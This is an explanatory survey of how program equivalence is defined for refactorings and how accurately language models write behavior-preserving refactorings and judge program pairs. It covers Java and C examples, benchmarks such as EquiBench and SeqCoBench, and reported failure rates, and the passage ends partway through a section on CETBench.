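# How reliably language models judge program equivalence and refactoring safety

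## What does it mean for a code change to preserve behavior?

Refactoring means rewriting code to improve its structure without changing what it does. For example, a programmer might rename a variable, split a long function in two, or move a method from one class to another. Large language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants, now write many of these changes, and developers also ask them whether a given change is safe. Answering requires judging program equivalence, the old computer science problem of whether two programs do the same thing. "The same thing" has several meanings, and whether a verdict is right can depend on which one is used.

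A small Java bug makes the difficulty concrete. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, a study of real refactoring bugs, describe a fault in IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used code editor. Here is their example with clearer names, starting with the original method:

```java
void show() {
    boolean ready = false;
    Object[] x = {};
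    if (ready) System.out.println(x[0]);   // never runs
    else       System.out.println("ok");
}
```

The array `x` is empty, so reading `x[0]` would be an error. The program never reads it, because `ready` is false, and it prints "ok". Now a programmer selects the `if` statement and applies Extract Method, a refactoring that moves the selected lines into a new method and leaves a call in their place. With an option named "Fold parameters" switched on, the editor produced this:

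```java
void show() {
    boolean ready = false;
    Object[] x = {};
    report(ready, x[0]);   // reads x[0] every time
}
void report(boolean ready, Object first) {
    if (ready) System.out.println(first);
    else       System.out.println("ok");
}
```

Java evaluates the arguments of a call before it enters the method. The new `show` therefore reads `x[0]` before `ready` is checked, and the program stops with an `ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException`. Both versions compile, and the moved lines are nearly identical to the old ones. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ IDEA developers could not understand the behavior change described in the initial bug report.

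If `x` and `ready` came from a caller instead, the two versions would differ only when `ready` is false and the array is empty or missing. In a codebase where no caller ever passes such an array, whether the refactoring is safe depends on the definition of "safe".

### Preconditions

Refactoring tools try to rule out such accidents with preconditions, which the code must meet before the tool may apply a change. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach to William Opdyke, who defined behavior preservation as producing the same outputs from the same inputs before and after the change. Opdyke listed seven properties to check: each class has a unique superclass, class names are distinct, member names are distinct, no class redefines a variable that it inherits, redefined functions keep compatible signatures, assignments stay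 type-safe, and references and operations stay semantically equivalent.

A tool can check the first six against the program text. The seventh nearly restates the problem. The Extract Method bug passes the first six. Preventing it would have taken a much narrower rule, that an expression must not be moved outside its guard if evaluating it can fail or have side effects. Tool developers have to think of each such rule themselves. In Eclipse, another Java editor, the Push Down Method refactoring moved a method containing the call `super.k()` into a subclass. There `super` refers to a different class, so a program that used to print 10 printed 20. Gheyi and colleagues point out that many tools check only some of the necessary preconditions, because a complete set is hard to define, each check takes real engineering work, and the programming language keeps changing.

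### Definitions of equivalence

Some notation helps here. For a function *f* and an input *x*, let ⟦*f*⟧(*x*) be the set of outputs that *f* can produce on *x*. "Input" covers everything the function reads, including memory, and "output" covers everything it leaves behind. An ordinary deterministic function has one output per input. If *f* runs forever on *x*, the set is empty, written ∅. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, use this notation to define three notions for an old version *f*₁ and a new version *f*₂:

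- Full equivalence: ⟦*f*₁⟧(*x*) = ⟦*f*₂⟧(*x*) for every *x*. The versions stop on the same inputs and give the same outputs, old bugs included.
- Partial equivalence: if ⟦*f*₁⟧(*x*) ≠ ∅, then ⟦*f*₁⟧(*x*) = ⟦*f*₂⟧(*x*). The versions have to agree only where the old one stops.
- Conditional equivalence: if ⟦*f*₁⟧(*x*) ⊨ φ, then ⟦*f*₁⟧(*x*) = ⟦*f*₂⟧(*x*). Here φ is a property that marks the behavior worth keeping, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Where the old version already violated φ, the new one may do something else.

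An older definition of partial equivalence is weaker. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, call two programs partially equivalent if they return the same value whenever both stop. A refactoring that hangs on an input where the old code returned 5 still passes under this definition, because there is no second result to compare. It fails under the definition of Charalambous and colleagues, although the soundness theorem for their tool covers only inputs on which both versions stop, so it doesn't rule out a new hang either. The Extract Method bug also passes under the older definition if the formal model leaves out exceptions and treats a crash as a run with no output. Godlin and Strichman therefore define a separate condition, mutual termination, which means that one program stops exactly when the other does. Partial equivalence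 and mutual termination together give full equivalence. For programs that are never meant to stop, such as operating systems, they define reactive equivalence, which means that the same sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs.

None of this establishes that either version is correct. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) state in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* that comparing a program with its previous version is weaker than checking it against a specification, because both versions may share a fault. The advantage of comparing versions is that nobody has to write a specification.

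Charalambous and colleagues give an example of a change that is unsafe under full equivalence but safe under conditional equivalence. A C function named `shrink` trims a box by a fixed margin. The old version mistakenly reduces only the width, by 2, and the new version reduces both the width and the height. Every box now has a different height from before, so full equivalence fails. But the function `usable_width`, which calls `shrink`, reads only the width, which is the same in both versions. If φ concerns the width, and one compares only the part of the output that φ concerns, the change passes. Full equivalence is the wrong test here because the change is a bug fix, not a refactoring, and the test would reject the fix.

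A weaker standard, client-observable equivalence, requires only that a particular program using a component behave the same with either version of it. Mora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Client-Specific Equivalence Checking*, describe two ways this can happen. The client may never trigger the difference, as when a library function starts returning 9 for inputs above 10 but the client calls it only with inputs of 10 or less. Or the client may trigger the difference and still behave the same, as when a client of the GMP arithmetic library already corrected a wrong sign that a later GMP release fixed. They examined 66 pairs of client and library function by hand and found the client unaffected by the library's change in 71% of them. Nearly half of the 66 pairs involve a single OpenSSL function that validates encryption keys; without those pairs, the share is 20 of 34, or 59%. Either way, many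 changes that break full equivalence make no difference to a given client. Developers of a public library can't make much use of this, though, because they don't know who all the callers are.

Compilers need a one-way notion. Languages such as C leave some operations undefined, signed integer overflow among them, and optimizers take advantage of the freedom. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement for LLVM, the toolkit on which many compilers rest. On every input, one of three rules applies:

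- If the old code triggers immediate undefined behavior, such as division by zero, the new code may do anything.
- If the old code returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an ill-defined value, the new code may return any value at all but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.
- If the old code returns a proper value, the new code must return the same value, again without immediate undefined behavior.

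A C compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with `true` when `x` is a signed integer. The two expressions differ only when `x` is the largest integer, where the addition overflows and the original's behavior is undefined. The reverse replacement is invalid because it introduces undefined behavior where the result used to be defined. Refinement therefore depends on which program came first. Where no undefined behavior can occur, refinement is the same as equivalence.

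Equivalence modulo tests is the easiest definition to measure, because checking it only requires running the tests. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, call two patches equivalent in this sense if and only if a repository's test suite gives identical pass and fail results for both. The result therefore depends on the tests as well as the code. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) describes errors in both directions. A patch can pass by a shortcut that no test covers, and a correct alternative can fail because a test requires some detail of the original implementation.

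Benchmarks do not use a single definition either. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 program pairs and applies a different standard to each source of pairs. Two C programs must have identical internal states at corresponding points, while two assembly programs need to agree only in specified output registers. Two graphics-processor programs must be mathematically equivalent, ignoring rounding, and two contest solutions must agree on every input that the problem statement allows. A rewrite that adds the same decimal numbers in a different order can therefore meet the graphics-processor standard but fail a bit-for-bit comparison. *EquiBench* includes the relevant definition in the prompt, but a developer who asks a model "is this refactoring safe?" usually doesn't provide one.

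### Why no algorithm can decide every case

No algorithm can correctly decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops, and no algorithm can solve that for every program. To see the connection, take any program P that needs no input. Let A return 0 at once, and let B run P and then return 0. A and B are fully equivalent exactly when P stops. Godlin and Strichman's partial equivalence, which compares outputs only when both programs stop, is undecidable too. If B instead returns 1 after running P, A and B are partially equivalent exactly when P never stops. Of the six notions of equivalence that Godlin and Strichman list, only k-equivalence is decidable, and only if the variables range over finitely many values. It compares only runs in which no loop repeats more than k times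 and no recursion goes deeper than k.

This limit applies to the general problem, and many particular pairs are easy to check. Sayedoff and Strichman show how to check a pair with an ordinary program verifier, by writing a small program that picks an arbitrary input, runs both functions on it and asserts that the results are equal. They also report a common belief that comparing closely related versions is easier than verifying a program from scratch, because a tool can exploit the code the versions share.

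Still, every tool has limits. Some check only part of a program's behavior. A test suite covers only the inputs it runs, and Alive2, the standard checker for LLVM, works at fixed integer sizes and follows loops only up to a set number of repetitions. Others may search forever without finding a proof, so in practice they can hit a time limit and return no answer. A language model is quick and nearly always gives an answer, but the answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

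Tools can also be designed to favor one kind of error over another. Charalambous and colleagues' checker replaces the old function with a looser description of it, so it may report a difference that does not exist, but if it proves that the two versions agree, the proof holds for the real function. FEAGENT, the model-based system in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, can abstain instead of giving a verdict.

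### Scoring a verdict

A verdict of "equivalent" or "safe" is a false acceptance if the change alters behavior, and a verdict of "unsafe" is a false alarm if the change preserves it. False acceptances are more dangerous because they let bugs into the software, while false alarms waste a reviewer's time.

Two standard measures are recall, the share of behavior-altering changes that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged changes that alter behavior. A paper that treats "equivalent" as the positive answer will report different numbers under the same names. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all changes that alter behavior.

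In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) collected refactorings from six language models and found that between 19% and 35% of them changed the program's results, depending on the model. The pooled rate is 26%. About a fifth of the faulty refactorings passed the existing tests. If every sound refactoring also passed, roughly 7% of those that passed were faulty.

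Now imagine a model that is right 90% of the time on altering and preserving changes alike, and give it 1,000 refactorings at each of three base rates:

| | 50% alter behavior | 26% alter behavior | 7% alter behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering changes flagged | 450 | 234 | 63 |
| False acceptances | 50 | 26 | 7 |
| False alarms | 50 | 74 | 93 |
| Precision | 90% | 76% | 40% |
| Faulty share of accepted changes | 10% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
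| Accuracy of always answering "safe" | 50% | 74% | 93% |

The model's recall and accuracy are 90% in every column. At the lowest base rate, most of its alarms are false, and a program that always prints "safe" is more accurate even though it catches no unsafe changes. The last column probably overstates the model's performance, since unsafe changes that pass a test suite may be harder to spot than average.

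The bottom row shows why many benchmarks use balanced sets. EquiBench has 200 equivalent and 200 non-equivalent pairs in each category, so random guessing scores 50% on average and always giving the same answer scores exactly 50%. An accuracy of 60% on a balanced set is therefore only slightly better than guessing. The baseline is higher on an unbalanced set, where always giving the more common answer scores above 50%. Ugare and Chandra cite a 50% random baseline for their set of 170 difficult patch pairs, but the separate accuracies they report for the two groups imply 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones, so always answering "equivalent" would score 59%. Separate accuracies for the two groups are more useful than a single overall figure because they show which of the two errors a model tends to make.

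Faults in the oracle, meaning whatever decides the right answer, also distort scores. Charalambous and colleagues found that nine pairs in the C portion of EqBench, an established benchmark, are labeled "equivalent" but are not. A correct verdict can also rest on bad reasoning. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) note in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* that a model may call two programs equivalent merely because they look alike, and still get full marks if they happen to be equivalent.

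There are three main ways to check equivalence without relying on a model's judgment. Differential testing, which *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses, runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Any disagreement is a confirmed counterexample, but agreement covers only the inputs tried. A symbolic equivalence checker turns both programs into logical formulas and searches for an input on which they differ, and it can rule out every such input within its bounds. For a machine-checked proof, a person or a model writes the argument for equivalence and a separate program validates each step, so nobody has to trust the author.

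## How often do AI-written refactorings change behavior?

The base rate of behavior-changing refactorings largely determines how many of a model's warnings are correct, but it is hard to estimate. Published failure rates range from under 2% to about 40%, largely because researchers variously counted refactorings, single test runs, or whole tasks that included other requirements.

### Short Python programs

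The most direct measurement is Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing experiment. They took 364 Python programs from the public benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short functions, and APPS, which contains complete programs. Six models rewrote each program twice, once to simplify it and once to make it faster, producing 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer instructed the models to return the original program if they could not change it safely. Making code faster goes somewhat beyond the usual meaning of refactoring, but both kinds of rewrite changed results in roughly 26% of cases.

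Dristi and Dwyer discarded 830 rewrites that failed to compile or timed out. They compared the other 3,538 with their originals on machine-generated inputs, 2,000 for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. They counted a rewrite as non-equivalent if even one output differed, which happened for 933 rewrites. Mistral's Codestral changed results most often, in 35% of its rewrites, followed by StarChat2 (34%), CodeLlama (26%), Qwen-2.5 and Olmo-3 (22% each), and OpenAI's GPT-4o (19%). The rate was higher for the longer programs in APPS (32%) than for those in MBPP (25%) and HumanEval (22%).

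These figures probably understate how often the models failed. If all 830 discarded rewrites had counted as failures, the overall failure rate would be 40% instead of 26%, although some of them may have been correct but slow. Programs that a model returned unchanged also counted as equivalent refactorings, so the failure rate among programs the models changed is likely higher. Generated inputs can also miss rare differences in behavior.

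The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites, or 22%. APPS has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has 3, yet each test suite missed about 22% of the faults. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code.

All six models are weaker than today's leading ones. OpenAI released the best performer, GPT-4o, in May 2024. The 19% to 35% range comes from older or smaller models that worked on short programs and could not run the code and correct their mistakes.

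### Java projects, before and after repair

In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) studied refactorings of real projects and let a model correct its mistakes. They asked four models to refactor methods and classes from ten open-source Java projects, each with at least 1,000 runnable tests. A refactoring passed if it compiled and passed all its associated tests. For the median project, 19% of GPT-4o's refactorings failed, 23% of Claude Sonnet's, 27% of Qwen2.5-Coder's and 34% of StarCoder2's. Adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference, and refactorings of whole classes failed about as often as refactorings of single methods.

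Many of these failures were not silent changes in behavior. Cordeiro and colleagues examined 300 of them by hand. Misunderstood context or invented code caused 24%, the largest group, and incorrect or inconsistent renaming caused 15%. A compiler would reject many of the failures caused by incomplete code (11%) or by syntax and structural errors (10%). Only 9% came from unhandled edge cases, which a reviewer is most likely to overlook.

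Results from the repair system, also called RefactorAssist, are further evidence that many failures were shallow. The system first restores deleted imports, balances brackets and corrects simple type mismatches, all without using a model. These mechanical fixes alone raised StarCoder2's overall pass rate from 68.4% to 80.3%, removing more than a third of the failures. For the remaining failures, GPT-4o wrote a diagnosis based on the error log and code changes, StarCoder2 used it to produce a new version, and the system reran the tests, for up to ten rounds. The best configuration reached a pass rate of 94.2%, with most of the gains in the first three rounds.

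More than 6% of the repaired refactorings may have altered behavior, because the same tests guided the repairs and scored them. A fault that the tests missed produced no error log, so the system had nothing to repair. If these tests miss faults about as often as the ones Dristi and Dwyer examined, a meaningful number of faults remain among the 94.2% that passed. This matters when a model is used as a final judge after the tests, because the faults left for it to find are the ones the tests missed.

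### Newer models and larger edits

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, report a much lower figure for a newer model, GPT-5.1. They asked it to improve the readability of 230 Java files from a public collection of textbook algorithms, and fed each result back until it had refactored the file five times. They also started from versions with meaningless names or no comments, and tried different prompts. Of the 230 files, 154 had usable unit tests, which the model was never shown. Of 59,489 test runs, 1,070 (1.8%) failed.

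That percentage is of test runs, not refactorings. Suppose each refactored file has eight tests and 1.8% of all test runs fail. About 14% of the files are broken if every failure is in a different file, but only 1.8% are if each broken file fails all eight tests. The percentage also includes test runs on the original files, and some of those runs failed because of the experimental setup.

Peitek and colleagues also used a lenient definition of behavior, excusing failures they considered superficial, such as a reworded error message or a method that now returned a general `List` where the test expected an `ArrayList`. Most developers would probably agree, but under full equivalence a new error message is a change in behavior, and a caller that needs an `ArrayList` may stop working. The remaining failures typically affected only edge cases, such as empty input. The pass rate dropped by less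 than 1% with each round of refactoring, and a later round occasionally fixed an earlier mistake.

The kind of edit matters as well as the model. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) gave 24,620 contest solutions to a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit them and use tools over many steps. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, and had no access to the tests. It refactored each file once using only its own judgment and once with a tool that reports structural problems such as overly long methods.

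Without the tool, the agent mostly renamed things. With it, variable renames fell from 41% to 16% of the agent's Java edits, and Extract Method rose from 6% to 45%. The share of runs that failed also rose with the tool, from 23% to 31% in Java, 18% to 21% in Python, and 38% to 40% in C++. These failures include code that didn't compile and runs that produced no file, but a larger share of them were failed tests when the agent used the tool.

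Extract Method may not have caused the whole increase, because the agent also took about twice as many steps when it had the tool. The pattern is still plausible, because renaming a local variable leaves few ways to go wrong, while moving code into a new method can change what runs and when. An agent that mostly renames variables will therefore have a low failure rate, which is a poor guide to how often its larger edits fail. Hagatulah and colleagues also deliberately added low-quality C++ and Java files to their sample, so their rates aren't estimates for ordinary code.

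### Inside repositories

Contest solutions and textbook algorithms have few or no outside callers. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) studied what happens when other files depend on the refactored code. They selected 150 files from 15 open-source Java projects. Five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refactored each file twice, once from a single prompt and once through a multi-step process with separate planning and checking stages. This produced 1,455 complete candidate files.

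The main result, that 93.8% of the candidates carry a "high" contract or dependency risk, is not a defect rate. The label applies if a rewrite changes a public method's signature, changes an annotation, or adds and removes at least five dependencies, among other triggers. Many sound refactorings make such changes, and 50 of the 60 candidates that demonstrably passed their tests had the label.

Two narrower measures are more informative, though neither involved running the code:

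- In 7.3% of candidates, at least one other file appeared to call a method that the new version no longer had. The prompts had listed the methods in use elsewhere and told the models to keep them. A Java compiler would normally catch a missing method, so this kind of breakage is disruptive but rarely silent.
- In 19.9%, the rewrite changed exception handling, conditions, important calls or framework code in a way that the researchers' checker treats as a possible change in behavior. A correct refactoring can trigger this check, and a faulty one can avoid it.

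Only 65 candidates, all from the multi-step process, had conclusive test results, and five of them (7.7%) broke a test. With a sample this small, the true rate for comparable files could plausibly be from about 3% to 17%. The multi-step process didn't significantly reduce the number of candidates with broken callers. Waseem and colleagues chose files that needed refactoring and that mostly had connections to other code, so the results don't represent Java files in general.

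In that experiment, each model could rewrite only one file. Coding agents can also update the callers. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 70 refactoring tasks in real repositories. Every model would have passed between 60% and 80% of the tasks if judged by tests alone. The full score also requires a model-based grader to confirm that the agent finished the restructuring and removed the old code. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49% and GPT-5.4 scored 44%.

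The 20% to 40% failure rate on the tests includes failures in new code that the task asked for, which don't show that the agent broke anything that used to work. One task, in the load-testing tool k6, called for a new method that returns a stored result when called again with the same input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed because its method repeated the work each time. But it left the old methods in place, so existing code that called them may have worked as before.

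Agents often leave large refactorings unfinished. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of refactorings across many files, compared the number of files that agents edited with the number in the reference solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 edited about as many files as the reference solutions on changes of up to about five files, but fewer on larger changes. They often edited the central files correctly but missed outlying callers, configuration files and test data. Some of these omissions are more dangerous than others because a compiler will usually report a missed caller in Java, while a missed caller in Python or an outdated configuration file may cause no error until the program uses it.

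### Which base rate to use

The units and the definitions of failure differ too much for an average of these results to mean anything:

| Experiment | What one unit is | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | A rewritten Python program that compiled and finished in time | Any differing output on generated inputs | 19–35%, by model |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | A refactored Java method or class | It doesn't compile or fails a test | 19–34%, by model; 6% after the best repair |
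| Peitek and colleagues | One run of one unit test | The test fails for a reason that isn't superficial | 1.8% |
| Hagatulah and colleagues | One agent run on one file | No file, a compile error or a failed test | 18–40%, by language and tool use |
| Waseem and colleagues | A refactored Java file with a conclusive test result | A relevant test breaks | 7.7% (5 of 65) |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | One attempt at a repository task | An old or new test fails | 20–40%, by model |

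Identical failure rates can measure different things. GPT-4o has a failure rate of 19% in both of the first two rows, but the first rate excludes code that doesn't compile and includes faults that ordinary tests miss, while the second does the reverse. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, calls for a standard measure because the meaning of "accuracy" varies so much among them.

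The right base rate therefore depends on which checks the refactorings have passed before they are judged. In raw output from an older or smaller model, something like a fifth to a third of the refactorings should be faulty, and many of those faults will be obvious. If a compiler and a test suite have already filtered the changes, the rate is much lower, as in the rough 7% estimate for Dristi and Dwyer's models.

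None of these experiments followed refactorings into a system with real users, so they can't show how often the changes cause failures in production. The closest figure comes from a study, cited by Hagatulah and colleagues, of 567 GitHub pull requests written by the coding agent Claude Code. Developers had to revise 45.1% of the merged ones, but a revision doesn't imply a bug, since it may concern style or project conventions. Reports of individual outages wouldn't provide a rate either, because nobody counts the refactorings that caused no trouble.

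There is also no good measurement for the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the only test evidence for that group comes from the set of 65 files. The one experiment that compared old and new programs on thousands of generated inputs used models from GPT-4o's class. Newer models probably do better, since each release from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 scored higher than the last on a subset of 30 refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas. It is unknown how much of that improvement comes from breaking less existing behavior and how much from finishing more of the requested work.

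## How accurately do models judge program pairs in benchmarks?

To measure a model's accuracy, researchers need program pairs they already know to be equivalent or not. No algorithm can decide equivalence for arbitrary pairs, so benchmark builders usually produce or select pairs by a method that settles the answer in advance, then show the model only the code.

EquiBench covers several programming languages and several kinds of change in six balanced categories of 400 program pairs each.

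### How EquiBench's pairs get their labels

One category concerns dead code, meaning code that never runs. Wei and colleagues, who built EquiBench, illustrate it with two short C programs. This is the first:

```c
char b[2];
static int c = 0;
int main() {
    char* p1 = &b[0];
    int*  p2 = &c;
    if (p1 == p2) {
        c = 1;        // never runs
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The second program is the same except for the condition:

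```c
    if (true) {
        c = 1;        // always runs
    }
```

The variables `b` and `c` are stored at different addresses, so `p1` and `p2` are never equal and the first program never sets `c` to 1. The second program always sets `c` to 1, so the two programs are not equivalent. Deleting the whole `if` block from the first program would produce a program equivalent to it.

Both programs print nothing and return 0, so running them shows no difference. They count as inequivalent only because this category compares internal states, so a model that compares only what the programs print and return will get this example wrong.

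The real dead-code pairs are much longer, 541 lines on average. Wei and colleagues generated random C programs and used a compiler-based tool to sort pieces of code into dead and live. The other categories rely on different tools:

| Category | Equivalent pairs | Inequivalent pairs | How a label could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code (C) | A tool removes code that never runs | The tool removes code that does run | The compiler's analysis has a bug |
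| GPU scheduling (CUDA, a language for graphics processors) | A compiler arranges the loops and memory use of one computation in two ways | The two programs come from different computations | The compiler has a bug |
| Superoptimized assembly | A verifier proves that a rewritten program matches the original | The two programs give different results on a test | The verifier has a bug |
| Contest solutions (Python) with a changed algorithm, changed names or both | The contest site accepted both solutions, or a tool renamed the variables in one | The site accepted one solution and rejected the other for a wrong answer | The site's tests missed a bug in an accepted solution |

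The assembly labels are the most reliable, because a verifier proved every "equivalent" label and a failed test supports every "inequivalent" one. The pairs come from a superoptimizer, a program that searches for the fastest sequence of instructions with the same effect. In one example, it replaces a loop that counts the 1s in a binary number with a single processor instruction. Pairs that neither the verifier nor the tests could settle presumably dropped out, so the category may leave out some of the hardest cases.

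The contest labels are less reliable, because a site accepts a solution after running a limited set of tests. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar set of contest solutions, PolyHuman, and examines 72 pairs on which OpenAI's o4-mini repeatedly disagreed with the label. The label was wrong for 17 of them. In four, the site's tests had missed a real counterexample. In the other 13, the contest problem allowed more than one correct answer, so two accepted programs could print different results. Sun and colleagues checked only pairs with such disagreements, so there may be more wrong labels among the rest. EquiBench's contest pairs could have the same faults.

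### Scores on EquiBench

Wei and colleagues gave 17 models the relevant definition and the two programs, and asked for a yes or no. The table shows accuracy in percent from the first version of their paper. Guessing would score 50% in every column. A later version covers 19 models and reports best scores of 63.8% and 76.2% in the two hardest categories, up from 62.3% and 68.8% in the first version.

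| Model | Overall | Dead code | GPU | Assembly | New algorithm | New names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.0 | 68.8 | 59.0 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 61.0 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| o1-mini | 71.5 | 55.8 | 50.7 | 74.2 | 80.0 | 89.8 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.6 | 38.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 43.2 | 49.5 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 87.0 | 73.8 |
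| Mean of all 17 models | 62.8 | 47.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 67.0 |

These scores are history now. The newest model in the table, o3-mini, dates from January 2025.

Several models did worse than random guessing on the 400 dead-code pairs. Random guesses would score between about 45% and 55% in 95% of trials, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 38.5% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Something about these programs must have biased it toward the wrong answer.

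On the GPU and assembly pairs, the models mostly erred by calling equivalent programs inequivalent. In the GPU category, o3-mini recognized 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the inequivalent ones. In assembly, the figures were 69.5% and 99.5%. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini showed the same pattern, and o1-mini recognized 2.5% of the equivalent GPU pairs. Wei and colleagues attribute these errors to how extensively the programs are restructured, since a GPU compiler or a superoptimizer can make equivalent programs look very different.

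For a reviewer, these errors are false alarms, but they are weak evidence that the models are cautious, because the inequivalent GPU pairs come from entirely different computations and are easy to reject. Wei and colleagues also tested a change closer to a real programming mistake. They took two equivalent GPU programs that multiply a matrix by a vector, which o3-mini had judged correctly, and removed each of the two synchronization barriers in the faster one in turn. A barrier makes parallel threads wait for each other. Without the first barrier, some threads can read data before others have finished writing it, and without the second, fast threads can overwrite data that slow ones still need. The model called both broken versions equivalent to the original. When they told it that synchronization instructions were missing, it corrected both verdicts and explained the fault.

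These are only two cases from one model, but they show why o3-mini's 90.5% accuracy on the inequivalent GPU pairs is a poor estimate of how often it would catch a bug in rewritten GPU code.

### Changing the prompt

Wei and colleagues varied the prompts given to four models and found little effect on accuracy. Adding four worked examples raised accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised o1-mini's accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered that of the other three models by 1.7 to 2.5 points.

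Another option is to ask the model more than once, but the evidence on this is mixed. Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini about 900 pairs three times each, and its answers were inconsistent on 162 of them (18%). Oza, Govil and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* that taking the majority of five answers did not significantly improve accuracy for the small open models they tried. Those models usually gave the same answer all five times, so voting could correct few errors.

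### Newer results on contest code

Few 2026 results exist for EquiBench. Sun and colleagues ran nine models on two of its Python categories. The best, o4-mini, scored 82% on pairs with a changed algorithm and 91% on pairs with changed names. The older o3-mini had scored 84.2% and 88.2%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

*Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a model trained on equivalence problems in Haskell, a functional programming language. The training improved the model's accuracy in several EquiBench categories but didn't cover the low-level reasoning that the dead-code, GPU and assembly pairs require. No leading 2026 model appears to have a published score in those three categories, so it is unclear how hard they still are.

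When both programs were in the same language, o4-mini rejected 16% to 20% of the equivalent pairs in PolyHuman. It accepted 7% of the inequivalent pairs in Python, 11% in Java and 17% in C++.

Both errors became more common on harder contest problems. From the easiest level to the hardest, false alarms rose from 17% to 46% and false acceptances from 5.5% to 33.3%. Part of the rise in false acceptances may come from the labels, because Sun and colleagues counted a solution as incorrect if it failed for any reason, including running out of time. A slow program that would eventually print the right answer was therefore labeled inequivalent to a fast one, and time limits probably matter more on hard problems.

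Of the 72 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly missed, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave the labeled answer on 36 and 31, respectively. All three models missed 24. These counts don't measure either newer model's overall accuracy, because Sun and colleagues chose pairs that o4-mini had failed on, and some of the labels are wrong.

### Small edits to short functions

SeqCoBench contains much simpler changes. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) introduced it in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, applying one edit at a time to short Python functions to produce 14,572 pairs. Edits meant to preserve behavior include renaming a variable, adding dead code, turning `a > b` into `b < a`, and converting a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Edits meant to change behavior include replacing `+` with `-`, `and` with `or`, or `True` with `False`. Some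 inequivalent pairs instead match a function with an unrelated one.

Each pair is labeled by the type of edit, so a label may be wrong if the edit doesn't have its intended effect. Replacing `+` with `-` is meant to change a program's behavior, but it changes nothing if the second number is always 0. An edit meant to preserve behavior can also fail, such as rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop that updates its counter at the end of the body. If the loop contains `continue`, which skips to the next round, it skips the update too, and the program may never stop. Maveli and colleagues had unit tests for the original functions, but say that they did not check whether the edited programs compile.

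Most open models of 2024 did badly on this benchmark. Maveli and colleagues scored them by average precision, which rewards a model for ranking equivalent pairs above inequivalent ones. A random ranking would score about 42%. CodeLlama-13B reached 71%, but the other seven language models scored between 34% and 51%. Simple measures of text overlap scored between 48% and 55%.

Two years later, Sun and colleagues tested newer models on a balanced sample of 500 SeqCoBench pairs. o4-mini judged 97% of them correctly, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, 95%. Accuracy and average precision are different measures, but single edits to functions of about eight lines are clearly no longer difficult for a good reasoning model.

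Results for weaker models depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Sun and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50% for Mistral-7B on SeqCoBench. Oza and colleagues tested the same version of the model, and it recognized 98% of the equivalent pairs and 81% of the inequivalent ones, or about 90% accuracy on a balanced set. The two groups used different prompts and samples, and the 40-point gap between their results is a good reason not to compare a small model's scores across papers.

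### Several edits at once

CETBench, built by Oza and colleagues, makes the changes harder to follow by combining them. They started with pairs of Python contest solutions and applied one to five randomly chosen edits. Each of the seven types of edit has a safe version and a faulty one. For example, the safe version of one edit reverses an `if` condition and swaps the two branches, while the faulty version only reverses the condition.

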